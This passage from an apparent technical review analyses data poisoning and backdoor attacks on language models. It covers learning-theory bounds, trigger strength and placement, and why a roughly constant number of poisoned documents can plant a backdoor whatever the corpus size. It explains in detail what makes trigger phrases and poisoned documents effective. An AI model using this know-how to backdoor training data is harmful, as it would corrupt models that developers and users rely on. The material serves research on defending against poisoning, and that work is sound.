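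Filters can also remove the language of a particular community. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 automated filters on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar. Thirteen were more likely to remove it than to remove mainstream English. A classifier labelled 0.18% of documents as African American Language in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered corpus, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, a strictly filtered one. These shares are probably too high, because native speakers who checked a sample from another corpus found identifiable features of the variety in fewer than half of the texts the classifier had selected.

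The filters in these studies targeted poor text, and finding a few hundred poisoned documents would require a much finer search. A filter that discards the most unusual 0.1% of a billion documents removes a million. Even if it catches all 250 poisoned documents, 3,999 of every 4,000 documents it discards are not poisoned. Down-weighting raises the same problem, because both outliers and minority examples can have high loss. *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering* (2022) points out that some robust training methods ignore high-loss examples, while methods meant to protect minority groups emphasize them.

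### When the share is the right measure

The share η is a sensible budget for attacks that try to make a model worse at everything, such as Poison Fountain, and for random noise and large amounts of low-quality text. These harm the model's performance on ordinary inputs, so average error measures the harm reasonably well.

Average loss can miss some of the harm from noise, even when the noise has no target. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, explicitly describe noisy web text as Huber contamination. They trained models with 124 million parameters on a corpus of 8 billion tokens with random tokens added. The loss on clean text rose by 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20% noise. Average accuracy on four classification tasks, using a simple classifier on top of the model, was 71.16% without noise and 71.26% with 20% noise.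 When the 5% of noise came from a narrow range of tokens instead, accuracy fell to 69.78%, although the loss on clean text was lower than with ordinary random noise.

An attacker would need to add 250 million noise documents to a corpus of a billion documents to make it 20% noise, which would increase loss by 1%. In their experiments, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents, one-millionth as many.

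Larger models can tolerate far more noise if they train for long enough. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) started with 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and added either random strings or other web documents with their words shuffled. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse with the added text. The 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with shuffled documents than without them, except at the largest amount, where they made up eight ninths of the data. The researchers expect that this run would also have overtaken the clean one with more training.

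Random strings don't imitate good text, so these results don't guarantee safety against a deliberate attacker who controls the same share of the data. The spam experiment by Suya and colleagues shows that 3% contamination can do much more damage when an attacker optimises it.

Noise may do so little harm for the same reason that a backdoor is hard to notice. Ru and colleagues assume that noise and clean text never share a context, so a model can learn to predict one without changing its predictions for the other. Mohri and colleagues make a similar argument with a simple linear model, which learns unrelated data without interference once it is large enough. Their experiments offer some support. The advantage from shuffled documents disappeared for the first token of a document, where the model has no context to show whether the rest will be shuffled. A trigger provides that kind of context,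 so a model can learn the attacker's behaviour without changing its other answers.

Fluent text of poor quality is harder to separate from good text. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025) reports lasting declines in several abilities after models continued pretraining on junk posts from Twitter/X. False statements can be even harder to filter out. Mohri and colleagues expect a model to learn that the capital of France is Copenhagen if it trains on enough statements saying so. In a small check of Common Crawl, they found few such errors. For astronomy questions, an average of 2.03 documents supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it. With so few documents on either side, someone trying to change the answer to one question would need to write only a few.

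## How much harm can an attacker do when aiming at one input?

Someone who wants a model to get one question wrong can spend the whole budget on that question. Learning theorists call this instance-targeted poisoning. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, describe it as a game:

1. The attacker picks the clean distribution D of inputs and their yes-or-no labels.
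2. N training examples and one target, an input with its label, come independently from D.
3. The attacker looks at all the training examples and the target, then changes up to ηN of the examples.
4. The learner trains on the result without knowing the target.
5. The attacker wins if the trained classifier gives the target the wrong label.

This model is nasty noise, except that the attacker also knows which input to target. Under nasty noise, the attacker must choose a single poisoned training set, and the harm is averaged over all inputs. The targeted attacker can choose a different training set for each input. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 equally common varieties of vegetable, and the attacker can spoil the answer for any one variety, but only one. The error under nasty noise is then 0.1%, while the targeted error is 100%, because the attacker can spoil whichever variety is the target.

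### A shrinking share and a fixed one

Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) proved in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* that if a learner can master a set of rules from clean data, some learner can also master it under targeted poisoning, provided that η tends to zero as N grows. The poison count m may grow too, but more slowly than N.

Their simplest learner trains on a random selection of √(N/m) examples and ignores the rest. With 1,000 poisoned documents in a billion, it picks 1,000 documents, and the chance that any of them is poisoned is at most 0.1%. This bound holds only if the attacker can't predict the selection. A second learner, which trains many models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote, works without that condition.

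If η stays fixed as N grows, the attacker can make some learners misclassify the target almost every time, however small η is. Gao and colleagues show this for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat surface. For example, the points might lie on two rings, one above the other, with "yes" as the correct label on the upper ring and "no" on the lower. The attacker flips the labels on a short arc around the target and on the opposite arc of the other ring. A tilted plane now fits every label, so the data show no sign of tampering, and a learner that fits them gets the target wrong. With η = 1%, the tilted plane is wrong about only 0.7% of the points. But the attacker can tilt it towards any point, so the targeted error is close to 100%.

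### An error of order dη

That result covers learners whose error on clean data falls to zero as the data grow. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) found in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* that a learner can do much better against the attacker by giving up some of that accuracy. Their learner also takes a vote among models, but each model trains on only about 1/(7η) examples, however many are available. With so few examples, the models may make mistakes even without an attack, but the attacker can corrupt the training data of at most about one model in seven.

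When some rule in the set labels everything correctly, this learner's targeted error is at most of order dη, where d is now the VC dimension. Hanneke and colleagues also proved that no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor, although their lower bound stops rising at an error of 1%.

The factor d comes from inputs the learner must learn about separately. Suppose a seed bank has 10 million records of whether a plant survives the winter. Most are about one common variety, but there are also 1,000 rare varieties, each with 0.01% of the records, or about 1,000. Knowing about one rare variety doesn't help with another, so there is a rule for every combination of their labels, and d = 1,000. With η = 0.0001, the attacker can change 1,000 records, about as many as one rare variety has.

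If the target is a rare variety, the attacker flips the labels on half of its records. The records are then split evenly between the two labels, as they would be if the true label were the opposite, so the learner can only guess. The rare varieties together make up 10% of the records (dη), and the learner guesses wrong on about half of them, so the targeted error is about 5%. Under nasty noise, the same budget allows an average error of only about 0.02%.

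### A thousand coins

Usually no rule is perfect. For example, the same variety may survive the winter in one garden and die in another. The natural measure is then the excess error, or how much more often the learner errs than the best rule in the set. Chornomaz and colleagues proved that the smallest excess error a learner can guarantee is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors and a cap of 1.

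Their argument begins with a learner who sees N tosses of one coin and has to guess one more. The attacker knows the result of that extra toss and can change ηN of the other N. Let η = 0.0001.

A good learner nearly always guesses tails if the coin lands heads 49% of the time, and nearly always guesses heads if it lands heads 51% of the time. Over that range, its chance of guessing heads has to climb from near 0 to near 1. If the range is divided into 100 steps of 0.02 percentage points, the chance must rise by about a percentage point on at least one of them. The attacker picks a coin in the middle of that step. When the last toss is heads, they lower the share of heads in the data by 0.01 percentage points, and when it is tails, they raise it by the same amount. The learner is then wrong about half a percentage point (√η/2) more often than if it had guessed at random.

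Now take d = 1,000 different coins, all equally common in the data, so each is tossed about 10,000 times in 10 million tosses. The attacker can change 1,000 tosses and uses them all on the target coin. The contaminated share is still 0.01% overall, but among the target coin's tosses it is 1,000 out of 10,000, or 10%, which is again dη. Replacing η with dη in the result for one coin gives √0.1, or about 32%, before constants, compared with 1% for a single coin.

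This shortcut has a gap, because the attacker has to fix all the coins before knowing the target, and a learner might infer something about one coin's bias from the tosses of the others. Chornomaz and colleagues close the gap by drawing each coin's bias independently at random, so that the other tosses carry no information about it. They also show that waiting for more data doesn't help, because for every learner there is a fixed distribution on which the attacker can force an excess error of order √(dη) at infinitely many training set sizes.

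### Why the learner has to be random

A deterministic learner, which always gives the same guess for the same data, can't achieve this rate. One such learner guesses whichever side of a coin came up more often. In a billion tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads is typically within about 16,000 of half. With η = 0.0001, the attacker can change 100,000 tosses, which is nearly always enough to put the majority on the wrong side. The learner is then wrong almost every time, while a blind guess would be right half the time. Hanneke and colleagues proved that for every deterministic learner there is a case like this, in which the attacker can force roughly twice the error of the best rule.

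Randomness removes the sharp threshold. The learner could steadily raise its chance of guessing heads from 0 when 49% of the tosses are heads to 1 when 51% are. Changing the share of heads by 0.01 percentage points then changes that chance by only half a percentage point. For general sets of rules, Chornomaz and colleagues choose a rule at random, with a probability that falls exponentially with its number of training errors. They also show how to convert any such learner into one with an equally good guarantee when the attacker sees its random numbers in advance.

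Training a language model involves randomness too, since the parameters start at random values and the documents come in random order. But developers don't design that randomness to smooth the model's answers near a tie, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

### The lethal dose

The VC dimension describes a whole set of rules, so the rates above don't depend on whether a particular input is easy or hard. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose a separate limit for each input. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which the best possible learner would probably get that input right. They conjecture that, in a training set of N examples, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned ones and still get that input right. The attacker in their model knows the clean distribution and can add and remove examples.

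Intuitively, if N/n of the N examples are poisoned, a random selection of n contains one poisoned example on average, so the learner can no longer count on drawing n clean ones. In the seed bank, it takes about 10,000 records to find one about a given rare variety, so n is about 10,000. With 10 million records, N/n is about 1,000, which is also the number of records about that variety.

Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture's scaling for three kinds of problem:

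- The learner can already sort the inputs into the right groups and only has to find out each group's name.
- The inputs have nothing in common, so the learner has to memorise every label.
- Each class follows a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction.

The proofs consider only learners that depend on the data, since a program that always gives the same answer is immune to poisoning and is sometimes right.

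N/n seems far too low when labels are very noisy. Suppose a coin lands heads 51% of the time. A learner needs about 2,500 tosses to have an 84% chance of seeing more heads than tails. With 10 million tosses, N/n is 4,000, but an attacker would have to change about 100,000 tosses to make the numbers of heads and tails equal. The mismatch grows as the coin gets closer to fair. Suya and colleagues raise the separate objections that n is usually unknown and hard to determine, and that the conjecture can be too pessimistic about attackers who only add examples and want to raise the overall error.

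Suppose 40 of a billion honest pages mention the Little Marrow vegetable show, and one such page is enough to learn who won. Finding one takes about 25 million random pages, so n is about 25 million. The dose is then N/n = 40 pages, far below the prankster's 1,000.

If the corpus grows tenfold with the same kind of text, n stays at 25 million and the dose rises to 400. If the new text never mentions the show, n also rises tenfold and the dose stays at 40. This matches the earlier guess about false claims on popular and obscure subjects.

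### Easy and hard targets

Experiments with images confirm that inputs differ widely in how vulnerable they are to attack. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 900 attacks, each meant to make an image classifier give one photograph of a plane a particular wrong label. The attacks covered 100 photographs and nine wrong labels for each, and every attack was repeated in eight training runs. The attacker could make tiny changes to 1% of the training images.

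The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks succeeded in every run and 17.44% succeeded in fewer than 40% of runs. Images that clean models labelled correctly throughout training were the hardest to attack. For some of the wrong labels, the average success rate on these images was as low as 47.28%, compared with 93.83% for images that clean models often got wrong.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the usual tests hide how often attacks fail on hard targets, because they average over random ones. Their attacker also knew the clean data, the type of model and the training procedure, and they note that attacks with less knowledge do much worse. An attacker who publishes web pages has less knowledge. But the failure of one known method doesn't prove that an image is safe. The study also leaves out backdoors, because their difficulty depends mostly on the trigger.

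Gao and colleagues compared simple classifiers with neural networks and found that the more accurate models, such as convolutional networks, could be more vulnerable to targeted poisoning. Two common methods for reducing overfitting didn't help. The researchers suggest that complex models fit the training data more closely, so an attacker can more easily make them misclassify a particular input.

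### Poisoning with true statements

The attacker doesn't always need false labels. *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) studies attackers who can only add correctly labelled examples, but as many as they like.

Suppose a program has to find the one stretch of the year, if any, when sowing turnips fails. In truth, every date works. The program returns the longest stretch without a recorded success. An attacker who wants it to reject 4 May adds true records of successful sowings on every date except those around 4 May. The longest gap now includes 4 May, so the program wrongly rejects that date although every record is true. A program that returned the shortest stretch compatible with the records would have been safe. Without an attack, both programs would be accurate given enough records.

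For linear classifiers in two or more dimensions, no learner is safe from an attacker who can add an unlimited number of correctly labelled examples. Even one added example can mislead a support vector machine, a standard method for finding linear classifiers. Blum and colleagues proved that the number of clean examples this method needs to resist a single such addition can grow exponentially with the dimension.

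They also studied attackers who can add only a limited number of examples. To keep the targeted error below ε against m poisoned examples, about dm/ε training examples are enough, up to a logarithmic factor, and for some sets of rules that many are necessary. With N training examples, the error is therefore about dm/N, which is again dη. Requiring correct labels makes no fundamental difference in the worst case in this setting, so checking the facts in each web document wouldn't rule out targeted poisoning, because a selection of true documents can also mislead.

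### From one input to a group

A real attacker may not know the exact wording of a question. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) considers attacks on a group of similar inputs, such as all questions about the Little Marrow show. These attacks cause errors on naturally occurring inputs, so they don't need a trigger. The paper proves that, under some assumptions, no defence can stop them.

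*Fragile Giants* (2024) places attacks on a group of inputs between those that lower accuracy everywhere and those that aim at known inputs. The attacker wants to lower accuracy within the group without changing it elsewhere. They can find a suitable group by clustering examples that have similar internal representations in the model.

### Answers that are guaranteed to be correct

Some learners can at least identify which of their predictions are safe. *Robustly-Reliable Learners Under Poisoning Attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) calls a prediction robustly reliable if it is certain to be correct as long as the attacker stays within a given budget, even if the attacker knows the target input. This is stronger than a guarantee that poisoning can't change the prediction, because the prediction might have been wrong without poisoning.

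If some rule in the set is perfect, the learner considers every rule that disagrees with at most ηN of the training examples. The perfect rule is among them because it disagrees only with examples that the attacker changed. If all of these rules give an input the same label, that label is correct. Otherwise, the learner abstains.

This caution is a drawback for rare subjects. Only 40 honest pages mention the vegetable show, so a rule that names the wrong winner disagrees with only 40 pages. A learner that allows for 1,000 poisoned pages can't exclude that rule and has to abstain, even if nobody has attacked it. According to *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, the general method of Balcan and colleagues is optimal but computationally inefficient, and their efficient version is for linear classifiers with a particular family of data distributions. A language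 model is also flexible enough to fit nearly all of its training text while giving almost any answer to one further question, so the rules that the learner can't exclude would hardly ever agree, and it would abstain nearly all the time.

### Does dη explain the constant number of documents?

The rate dη suggests a reason why the size of the corpus might not matter. Developers tend to train larger models on larger corpora, and a larger model can fit more arbitrary combinations of labels. Suppose that d grows in proportion to the number of documents, so that d = κN for some constant κ. Then

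dη = κN × m/N = κm.

N cancels out, and the possible harm depends only on the number of poisoned documents.

This is a heuristic and can't predict how many documents an attack needs. The theorems cover yes-or-no labels and the worst possible distribution, whereas language models choose among many tokens in ordinary text. Using a model's parameter count as d would also give an impossible error rate. The hypothetical corpus of a billion documents suits a model with 75 billion parameters, so κ would be 75 and a single poisoned document would give dη = 75, but an error rate can't exceed 1.

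The experiments give the heuristic mixed support. In the agent study by Hu and colleagues, larger models learned the backdoor better from the same poison in a corpus of the same size, as expected if d matters. But Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the same model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, on datasets of different sizes, so d was fixed. The number of poisoned examples needed should then have grown in proportion to the dataset, but it hardly grew, so the growth of models can't be the whole explanation.

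Gao and colleagues' theorem seems to conflict with the experiments even more directly. If m stays at 250 while N grows, η tends to zero, and the theorem implies that targeted poisoning becomes harmless in the limit. But 250 documents worked at every size Souly and colleagues tried.

One reason is that Gao and colleagues keep the set of rules fixed while the data grow, whereas developers usually enlarge the model too. Their guarantee is also for specially designed learners, whereas ordinary pretraining trains one model on all the documents. One of these learners trains on a small random selection of the data. To copy it with a billion training documents and keep the chance of including any of 1,000 poisoned ones below 1%, a developer would need about 100 trillion documents to choose from.

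The most important difference is that the theorem draws the target from the clean distribution. A trigger that is rare in that distribution adds as little to the targeted error as to the average error, so a model can satisfy the guarantee and still have a perfect backdoor. The person who uses the trigger adds it to the input deliberately. Gao and colleagues therefore treat backdoors as a separate kind of attack that combines poisoned training data with a change to the input at test time.

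## Why can a trigger be taught with so few documents?

Manoj and Blum represent a trigger as a patch function, which turns any input into another one. For a spam filter, the patch might add "seven green kettles" to a message. They require that the patch leave the correct answer unchanged, so a spam message with the phrase added is still spam.

The attacker picks a patch and a target label, then draws m clean examples from the other class. The attacker patches these examples, gives them the target label and adds them to the training set. The learner then chooses any rule in its set that fits every training example. The attack succeeds if this rule does well on clean inputs and gives the target label to nearly every patched one. The attack must work no matter how many clean examples the learner has.

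### Room for a second rule

Whether such an attack exists depends on what Manoj and Blum call the memorization capacity. Take a set of rules, the correct rule h* and the clean distribution D. The capacity is the largest number k of separate groups of inputs such that, for each of the 2ᵏ ways to assign one label to each group, some rule in the set

- gives every input in each group its assigned label
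- agrees with h* on inputs from D with probability 1.

It is the number of extra facts the learner could store without changing its answers on clean data, and it can't exceed the VC dimension.

Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor attack exists if the capacity, counting only groups that the allowed patches can produce, is at least 1. With a capacity of k, the attacker can plant k backdoors with different triggers at once. If the capacity is zero, no attack can meet their conditions.

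Linear classifiers show both cases. Suppose a spam filter gives each of 10,000 words a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a message. If clean messages use only 8,000 of these words, the other 2,000 weights don't affect clean messages, and an attacker can use any of them. In general, if the clean data lie in an s-dimensional part of a d-dimensional space, the capacity is at least d − s. If d is large enough compared with s, almost any random direction will work, so the attacker doesn't need to know which part the clean data lie in. But if the clean data fill a solid convex region, any change to the boundary between the classes changes the answer for some clean inputs, so the capacity is zero.

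Under the definition, a phrase adds to the capacity only if a backdoored rule that uses it disagrees with h* with probability zero on clean messages. If one clean message in a billion contains "seven green kettles", that probability is one in a billion, so the phrase adds nothing. Nobody would notice such rare disagreement, so a capacity of zero offers less protection than it seems to.

The theorem also gives a number of poisoned examples that is enough, which is of order

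(d + log(1/δ))/ε,

where d is the VC dimension, ε is the share of patched inputs on which the backdoor may fail, and δ is the probability that the whole attack fails. For the spam filter, d is about 10,000, so a backdoor that works 95% of the time would take about 200,000 examples, ignoring constants. This count doesn't depend on the amount of clean data, but it does grow with d. If developers enlarge the model along with the corpus, and d grows in proportion to N, the formula becomes a fixed share. It therefore doesn't explain why 250 documents worked for models with both 600 million and 13 billion parameters.

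### Filtering and robust learning

A backdoor with a rare trigger barely changes a classifier's average error, so Manoj and Blum also use a stricter measure, the robust loss. This is the share of examples that the classifier gets wrong under the worst allowed patch. A backdoored classifier has a high robust loss even if the trigger never appears by chance, because one patch makes it wrong about nearly every input of the attacked class. A classifier without the backdoor may be wrong only about the poisoned training examples, so if there are few of these, minimising the robust loss favours that classifier.

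They then show that two tasks are nearly equivalent. The first is to filter the training set well enough that minimising the robust loss on the remaining data produces a good classifier. The second is to produce, by any method, a classifier with a low robust loss on new inputs. When at most a third of the data is poisoned, a good enough filter yields a robust learner. When at most a sixth is poisoned, a learner that can tolerate twice the actual share yields a filter. A developer therefore can't avoid having to find the poison by inventing a better learner, because that learner would also solve the filtering problem.

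Both directions assume that the learner knows which patches are possible. This is reasonable for small changes to an image, but in text almost any phrase could be a trigger. The two tasks require equivalent amounts of data, but neither is necessarily fast, because the learner still has to search for the worst patch.

### When one example is enough

Manoj and Blum's attacker needs many examples partly because the learner may choose any rule that fits, including one that fits the poisoned examples but ignores the trigger elsewhere. Many real learners also prefer small weights, which leaves fewer rules to choose from. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that a single poisoned example can be enough against such a learner.

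Their linear classifier minimises

½‖w‖² + C × (the sum of the losses on all training examples),

where w is the list of weights and C sets the importance of errors. The loss on an example falls to zero once the classifier gets it right by a margin of 1. The attacker adds one example in a random direction, with a length r that satisfies

r > ½(NqR + √(N²q²R² + 4/C)).

Here R is the length of the longest clean example, and q is an upper limit on the cosine of the angle between the trigger's direction and any clean example.

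If there is no overlap, q is zero and the condition becomes r > 1/√C. This doesn't depend on N, so one example is enough however large the corpus is. Peinemann and colleagues also prove that the poisoned classifier then gives the same answers on clean data as a classifier trained without the poison. If there is any overlap, the required length grows in proportion to N. With a billion examples and an overlap of 0.01, the poisoned example would have to be about 10 million times as long as the longest clean one. This is a worst-case bound, and much shorter examples worked in tests on real datasets.

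Earlier proofs for a single example assumed the attacker knew all the training data. This one assumes the attacker knows only general facts such as N, C and R. But it also assumes they can make the trigger as strong as they like, both in training and afterwards, and the author of a web page can't make a word 10 million times stronger. Nor does the proof account for filters that might detect the attack.

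### A stronger trigger for a smaller share

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) calculates how strong a trigger must be for each share of poisoned data. The clean data form two equal-sized classes, each normally distributed. The attacker takes some examples from one class, shifts them by a distance α in the trigger's direction and gives them the other label. At test time, the attacker shifts inputs by the same α.

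The model is a single quadratic neuron,

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c,

and the sign of f(x) gives the class. The direction u is the feature to which the neuron responds. Seddik and Seddik compare a linear version, where β is zero, with one where u is aligned with the trigger. The linear version stands for a network whose internal features stay frozen during training, and the other for a network that has learned to recognise the trigger.

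To reach a given attack success rate as η shrinks, α must grow as η^(−1/2) with frozen features, but only as η^(−1/4) with learned ones. In the linear model, the poisoned examples move the weight in the trigger's direction by an amount proportional to ηα. A triggered input lies a distance α along that direction, so its output changes by about ηα². Keeping this change constant gives the η^(−1/2) rate. In the quadratic neuron, β changes in proportion to ηα², and a triggered input multiplies that change by another α², so the output changes by about ηα⁴. Keeping this constant gives the η^(−1/4) rate.

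In both versions, accuracy on clean data falls only in proportion to η², so the attack is hard to notice. This rate may understate the damage to language models. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, prove that damage to clean performance generally grows as η² when the training loss is smooth and has a well-defined minimum. But in their pretraining runs, it grew as a non-integer power of η that varied with model size and training time. They measured general damage and did not test backdoors.

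Seddik and Seddik checked their rates on artificial data and three image datasets, and the measured exponents were close to −1/2 and −1/4. On handwritten threes and eights, poisoning 1% of one class with the same trigger gave a success rate of 97% with the quadratic feature and 15% without it. However, they tested these rates only with 1% to 36% of a class poisoned, far above the shares in the pretraining experiments. They also set u by hand. When they trained it instead, its overlap with the trigger reached 60% to 95% of the maximum.

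### When a stronger trigger backfires

An attacker may not be able to use the same trigger strength in training and at test time. For example, a sticker on a road sign is limited in size, while a poisoned training image can contain a trigger of any size. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) therefore hold the test trigger fixed and vary only the training trigger. They study linear models in which the number of weights grows in proportion to the number of examples.

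For the squared loss and small η, the learned weight in the trigger's direction is about

Kηα/(1 + Lηα²),

where K and L don't depend on α. The weight rises at first, peaks at α = 1/√(Lη) and then falls. An example with a very strong trigger needs only a small weight to get the attacker's label, so training has no reason to make the weight large. A trigger of ordinary strength then has little effect on the finished model. Flynn and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in a deep image classifier with 5% of its data poisoned.

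They also prove that the best direction for a trigger is the one in which the clean data vary least. Seddik and Seddik's formula implies this too, although they write the opposite. This result fits the idea of spare capacity, since the clean data leave a direction unused if they don't vary in it at all.

### Do these models explain a constant count?

Seddik and Seddik offer their result as a mechanism for the constant number of poisoned documents. If m stays the same while N grows tenfold, the poisoned share η falls to a tenth, and the trigger must become 10^(1/4) ≈ 1.8 times as strong, or 3.2 times as strong with frozen features. But Souly and colleagues didn't strengthen the trigger for larger corpora, and under the model a trigger of fixed strength needs a fixed share. Their largest corpus was 43 times the size of the smallest, so it should have needed 43 times as many poisoned documents,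 or a trigger 2.6 times as strong. Learned features reduce how much the trigger must be strengthened as the share shrinks, but the model still doesn't produce a constant count.

A larger network might respond to the same phrase more strongly, which would have the same effect as a stronger trigger. But the explanation still fails for GPT-3.5 Turbo, because the model's size stayed the same.

The share matters in these models because their clean data vary in every direction, including the trigger's. Adding clean examples therefore holds the trigger's weight closer to zero. In the formula of Flynn and colleagues, K and L are both proportional to

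1/(λ + ts²),

where s² is the variance of the clean data in the trigger's direction, λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights, and t is a number that depends on the loss and the data. Suppose that the trigger phrase appears in k honest documents however large the corpus is. Then s² is about k/N. If λ also shrinks in proportion to 1/N, N cancels from η/(λ + ts²), and the learned weight depends on m. Flynn and colleagues keep λ fixed, so this goes beyond what they prove. It suggests that a constant count requires both a phrase that doesn't become more common in honest text as the corpus grows and a penalty that becomes weaker.

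### An illustration with one weight

The role of the penalty is easier to see in an invented model with a single weight, w, which matters only when "seven green kettles" is present. No clean document contains the phrase. When it appears, the model praises turnips with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)), which is 50% before any training. The learner minimises

η·log(1 + e^(−w)) + (λ/2)w².

The first term is the loss on the poisoned documents, and the second is the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

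w(1 + eʷ) = η/λ,

so the result depends only on the ratio of η to λ. The table shows the probability of praise for m = 1,000 poisoned documents.

| Documents in the corpus | λ fixed at 10⁻⁸ | λ = 10/N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 97% | 97% |
| 10 billion | 84% | 97% |
| 100 billion | 60% | 97% |
| 1 trillion | 51% | 97% |

Whether the trigger is learned depends on the share of poisoned documents if λ is fixed, but on their number if λ is proportional to 1/N, because η/λ is then m/10 for every N. λ is proportional to 1/N when the learner adds up the losses on all examples and applies one fixed penalty to the total, as in the classifier of Peinemann and colleagues, because dividing by N to get the average loss also divides the penalty by N. This scaling also corresponds to treating the penalty as a prior belief about w that is worth a fixed amount of evidence, however much data there is.

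If honest documents contain the phrase and never praise turnips after it, they lower w. Without any penalty, the best w then makes the probability of praise equal to the poisoned share of the documents with that phrase. With 1,000 honest documents and 1,000 poisoned ones, that probability is 50%. If the corpus grows tenfold and the phrase is as common in the new text, the same 1,000 poisoned documents bring it to only 9%, so the attacker again needs to poison a fixed share of the corpus. The agent study by Hu and colleagues doesn't fit this account, because a trigger made of an ordinary string worked much better there than a rare one.

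### What happens step by step

Developers don't find the exact minimum of a loss. They take a limited number of gradient steps, which gives a second route to a constant count. In the one-weight model, a document without the phrase has no gradient for w, so under plain gradient steps without a penalty only poisoned documents move it. Each one raises w by about g/(1 + eʷ), where g is the learning rate divided by the number of documents in a batch. After m of them,

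w + eʷ ≈ 1 + gm.

N doesn't appear, so clean documents add training time but have no effect on the backdoor.

According to the formula, halving the learning rate doubles the number of documents an attacker needs. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, though, a learning rate 16 times lower raised the number for GPT-3.5 Turbo only 4.5-fold. When they fine-tuned Llama with a learning rate that fell steadily towards zero, poison placed at the end of training was much less effective than under a constant rate, as the formula suggests.

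Poisoning is less efficient when poisoned documents are packed densely into batches, which Souly and colleagues tentatively attribute to fewer gradient steps. The one-weight model doesn't reproduce this effect. In the model, each step on a poisoned document makes the next step smaller, so ten documents in one batch should move w at least as far as ten in separate batches.

Separate steps help if each one builds on the last, as can happen when a network learns a new feature. Suppose that every poisoned document strengthens a feature by 10% of its current size. Ten separate steps multiply it by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, while one step with all ten documents only doubles it. Adam, a common training algorithm for language models, may also contribute because it divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients. A batch with ten poisoned documents may therefore move a rarely used parameter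 little further than a batch with one. If this effect held in full, dense batches would be far less efficient than Souly and colleagues found, so it can be only part of the reason.

### Shared parameters and weight decay

A real language model uses every parameter for more than one phrase. The parameters that process "green" and "kettles" also process ordinary text, so training on clean documents does change them. This would explain why further clean training gradually weakens a backdoor.

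Earlier clean training can matter too. Souly and colleagues found that 20 poisoned examples planted a backdoor in Llama when they came at the beginning of fine-tuning, but not when they came at the end, after training on harmless requests. A late attack needed fewer poisoned examples when the dataset had 1,000 examples than when it had 10,000. In the one-weight model, the clean examples could not have made a difference in either case. The team has no good explanation and calls the result path dependence.

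Weight decay, a common form of the penalty, shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, whether or not the batch contains the trigger. Suppose the learning rate is 0.0003 and the decay setting is 0.1, so each step removes 0.003% of a weight. Training on the hypothetical corpus of a billion documents takes 500,000 steps. If 1,000 of those documents are poisoned, they are about 500 steps apart, and the weight shrinks by about 1.5% between them. In a corpus ten times as large, the same 1,000 documents are about 5,000 steps apart, and the weight shrinks by about 14%.

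If training continues long enough, the weight settles where each poisoned document adds as much as decay removes before the next one. That level depends on the share η, as it does with a fixed λ. At this decay rate, an unused weight takes about 23,000 steps to halve. The weight would depend on the number of poisoned documents in much shorter runs, and increasingly on their share in much longer ones. The finding that a constant number is enough might therefore not hold in training runs longer than those Souly and colleagues tried.

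Decay probably did not weaken the backdoors in their tests, though, because at the assumed rate it would remove only about 5% of a weight over 1,700 clean steps. Changes to shared parameters are a more likely cause.

### Do larger models need fewer examples?

Larger models could offset some of the dilution by learning more from each poisoned document, and studies of memorisation offer a way to estimate how much. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports how many times a model must see a passage before it can recite much of it word for word. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about 64 exposures, one with 3 billion about 32, and one with 8 billion about 16.

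A model eight times as large thus needed a quarter as many exposures to recite a passage. The largest model in the main poisoning experiments was 22 times the size of the smallest, so the same trend would reduce the number of documents needed by a factor of about 8. If dilution alone raised that number 43-fold, the net increase would still be more than fivefold, but the experiments are consistent with an increase of at most 2.5-fold. On this estimate, larger models may cancel part of the dilution, but they can't cancel all of it unless dilution is much weaker than proportional. The estimate is only a rough guide, because reciting a passage is a different task from learning a trigger.

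Models do seem to differ most in how well they learn rare material, which is what matters for poisoning. *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) compared models of different designs and sizes trained on the same text. Most did about equally well on facts that appeared often, but they differed notably on rare ones.

Models may also learn faster as training goes on. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) ranks sequences by how common they are and finds that models need fewer presentations to memorise the rarer ones, which tend to first appear later in training. In 12-layer models, a sequence ten times further down the ranking needed about a fifth as many presentations. The largest single-layer model, with 57 million parameters, learned some new sequences after one presentation. If the same is true of poisoned documents, those that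 appear late in a long run would have a larger effect, which would offset some of the weight decay.

The Pythia experiments showed no sign of this, since early and late copies of the model learned the backdoor equally fast.

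## Can training certify that a given number of poisoned documents will not matter?

A certificate is a proof that a model's output on one input would stay the same under any poisoning up to a stated budget. Most of these budgets count examples, which suits attacks that need a fixed number of documents. Steinhardt and colleagues bounded the average loss, whereas a certificate covers the answer to a single prompt, which can contain a trigger.

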